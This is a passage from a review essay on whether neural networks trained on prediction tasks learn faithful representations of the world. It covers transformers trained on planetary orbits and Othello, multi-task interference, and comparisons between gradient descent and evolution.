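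The agreement between language and vision models is also limited. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models when captions are clean and informative, but that a language model and a vision model are still much less alike than two models of the same kind. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. Even genuine agreement on local structure would not justify claims about a single structure of reality. Models trained on similar human data could also agree because the same things are missing from that data.

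### Good predictions without the expected law

A network can predict its world accurately without representing the laws that govern it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

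They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The network's predictions produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of those formulas did not include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

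Part of this failure may come from the test. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. Two planets of different mass can therefore follow almost the same path, so training the network to predict positions did little to make it distinguish them. This does not explain why distance was missing from three of the formulas.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the problem to the network's input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only partly, as the best linear decoder explained 86 percent of the variation in position. When Liu and colleagues tested a simpler world, the network learned the order of the bins better with more data and fewer bins. Offsetting a doubling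 in the number of bins took a little more than twice as much data. The benefit of fewer bins resembles the result of the perceptual simulations, in which having few percepts favoured ordered ones.

They then gave transformers continuous coordinates with some noise and varied how many recent positions the network could use. They fixed the strength of the sun's gravity in their simulations and measured force without the planet's mass, which avoids the problem with the earlier test. The table shows how much of the variation in two kinds of quantity a linear decoder could explain.

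| Positions available | Gravitational force | Size and shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a short memory calculated something like Newton's force, while the one with a long memory fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and made more accurate predictions. Both networks represented real features of the orbit, but the task did not determine which ones. Training on orbit prediction alone does not favor the law that would also work for rockets or falling stones.

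### Is next-word prediction one task or many?

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text, which is formally a single objective. In *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) studied how models learn to use words such as "any" and "ever", which occur mostly in negative sentences and a few similar settings. They concluded that separate tasks arise naturally within the single objective. Huh and colleagues also treat language modelling as a diverse set of tasks.

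Under the definition of a task used in the perceptual models, predicting ordinary text involves many tasks. One text may continue "The water in this pool tastes" and another "Eggs laid in this pool usually". Both continuations depend on salinity, but in different ways, as feeding and egg-laying do for the frog. A large collection of text contains many such questions about the same things, whereas a collection of orbits contains only the question of where the planet will be next.

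Which states a prediction task distinguishes also depends on how many steps ahead it covers. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of an agent walking along a line of up to five positions. At each step the agent can go left, go right or stay, but it can't walk off either end. With five positions, the legal next moves distinguish the left end, the right end and the middle, but not the three middle positions from each other. Legal sequences of two moves distinguish all five. For instance, the agent can take two steps left from position 3 but not from position 2.

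When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on small new tasks, the networks tended to treat positions alike if they had the same legal next moves. The researchers found the same in networks trained on the board game Othello. When a network had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one.

A transformer can merge such states without losing information it will need later, because it can look back over all the earlier moves at every step. Networks that have to carry a summary forward cannot look back in this way. They generalised better than the transformer on the line of positions but had no consistent advantage in Othello.

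Next-word prediction therefore amounts to many tasks when predicting the data requires answering many different questions about the same hidden state. Otherwise it is close to a single task. The planetary results show that a large amount of data and near-perfect prediction cannot make up for a lack of variety in the questions, but they provide little evidence about what language models learn from varied text.

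### When added tasks do damage

Training on more tasks does not always help. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to the seven-task network's world and trained the network further on questions about them. The network could then use the new cities in its other tasks if the questions were about angles, but not if they were about distances.

Combining distance with another task often gave worse results than using the other task alone. When further training included the distance task, a decoder fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when it didn't. Yet a network trained on the new cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others. The distance task was therefore compatible with an accurate map, but using it to add new cities later put them outside the network's existing map.

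Meng and colleagues found that the choice of tasks can matter more than their number. They gave networks twenty examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. Networks already trained on four other tasks got 0.3 percent of answers right, and those trained on eight got 72 percent. The eight included finding the number *after* a given one, and without that task the score fell to 17 percent. Networks trained on 16 tasks scored only 21 percent, or 36 percent with twice as much training. Too little training explains some of that drop, but apparently not all.

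Mixed training can also make performance worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) compared agents trained in several environments at once with agents trained in each environment separately. Mixed training lowered performance by 1.3 percent when the agents received the environments as text and symbols, and by 10.7 percent in the multimodal versions. The study measured performance, so it does not show whether the agents' representations became less faithful. In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026), networks handled new tasks better and forgot fewer old ones when the training tasks were richer and more closely connected.

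### Gradient descent and evolution

Gradient descent uses much more detailed information than natural selection. It computes how a small change to each connection would affect the error, whereas selection acts on whole organisms through their reproductive success. Gradient descent can therefore preserve distinctions that matter too little for selection to maintain against mutation. Mutation eroded such distinctions in most of Dalla Riva's populations. In this respect, trained networks probably represent the world more faithfully than evolved perception would.

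The ordered code that Johnston and Fusi found raises a similar doubt, since selection on performance alone would not favour it over a scrambled one. The theorem by Vafidis and colleagues applies more readily to evolution, because its conclusion follows from good performance under noise, however the agent came to perform well. But it requires the agent to estimate probabilities accurately, and an animal that only has to choose the better of two pools may not need to do that.

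Another comparison suggests that evolution can produce more orderly representations than gradient descent. On the website Picbreeder, people bred images by repeatedly choosing which ones would have offspring, and a small evolved network draws each image. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that these networks differ radically inside from networks trained by gradient descent. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that units in the evolved networks often stand for coherent, recognisable features of the image. In networks trained by gradient descent to draw exactly the same image, the units formed disorganised patchworks, and small changes to the connections disrupted the picture incoherently.

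Since the two networks draw the same picture, we can't tell from their output which has the better internal structure. A network's history can also have lasting effects on its representations in ordinary training. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found that small networks for recognising handwritten digits could match in accuracy while their representations still depended on how their training began, even after 50,000 further updates.

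The Picbreeder comparison varies both the search method and the goals, so either could have produced the coherent features. The evolved networks came from a long series of human choices with no fixed target, while the trained copies had a single image to reproduce from the start. To separate the two effects, one could evolve networks towards a fixed image and use gradient descent to train others through the same series of intermediate images that the breeders chose.
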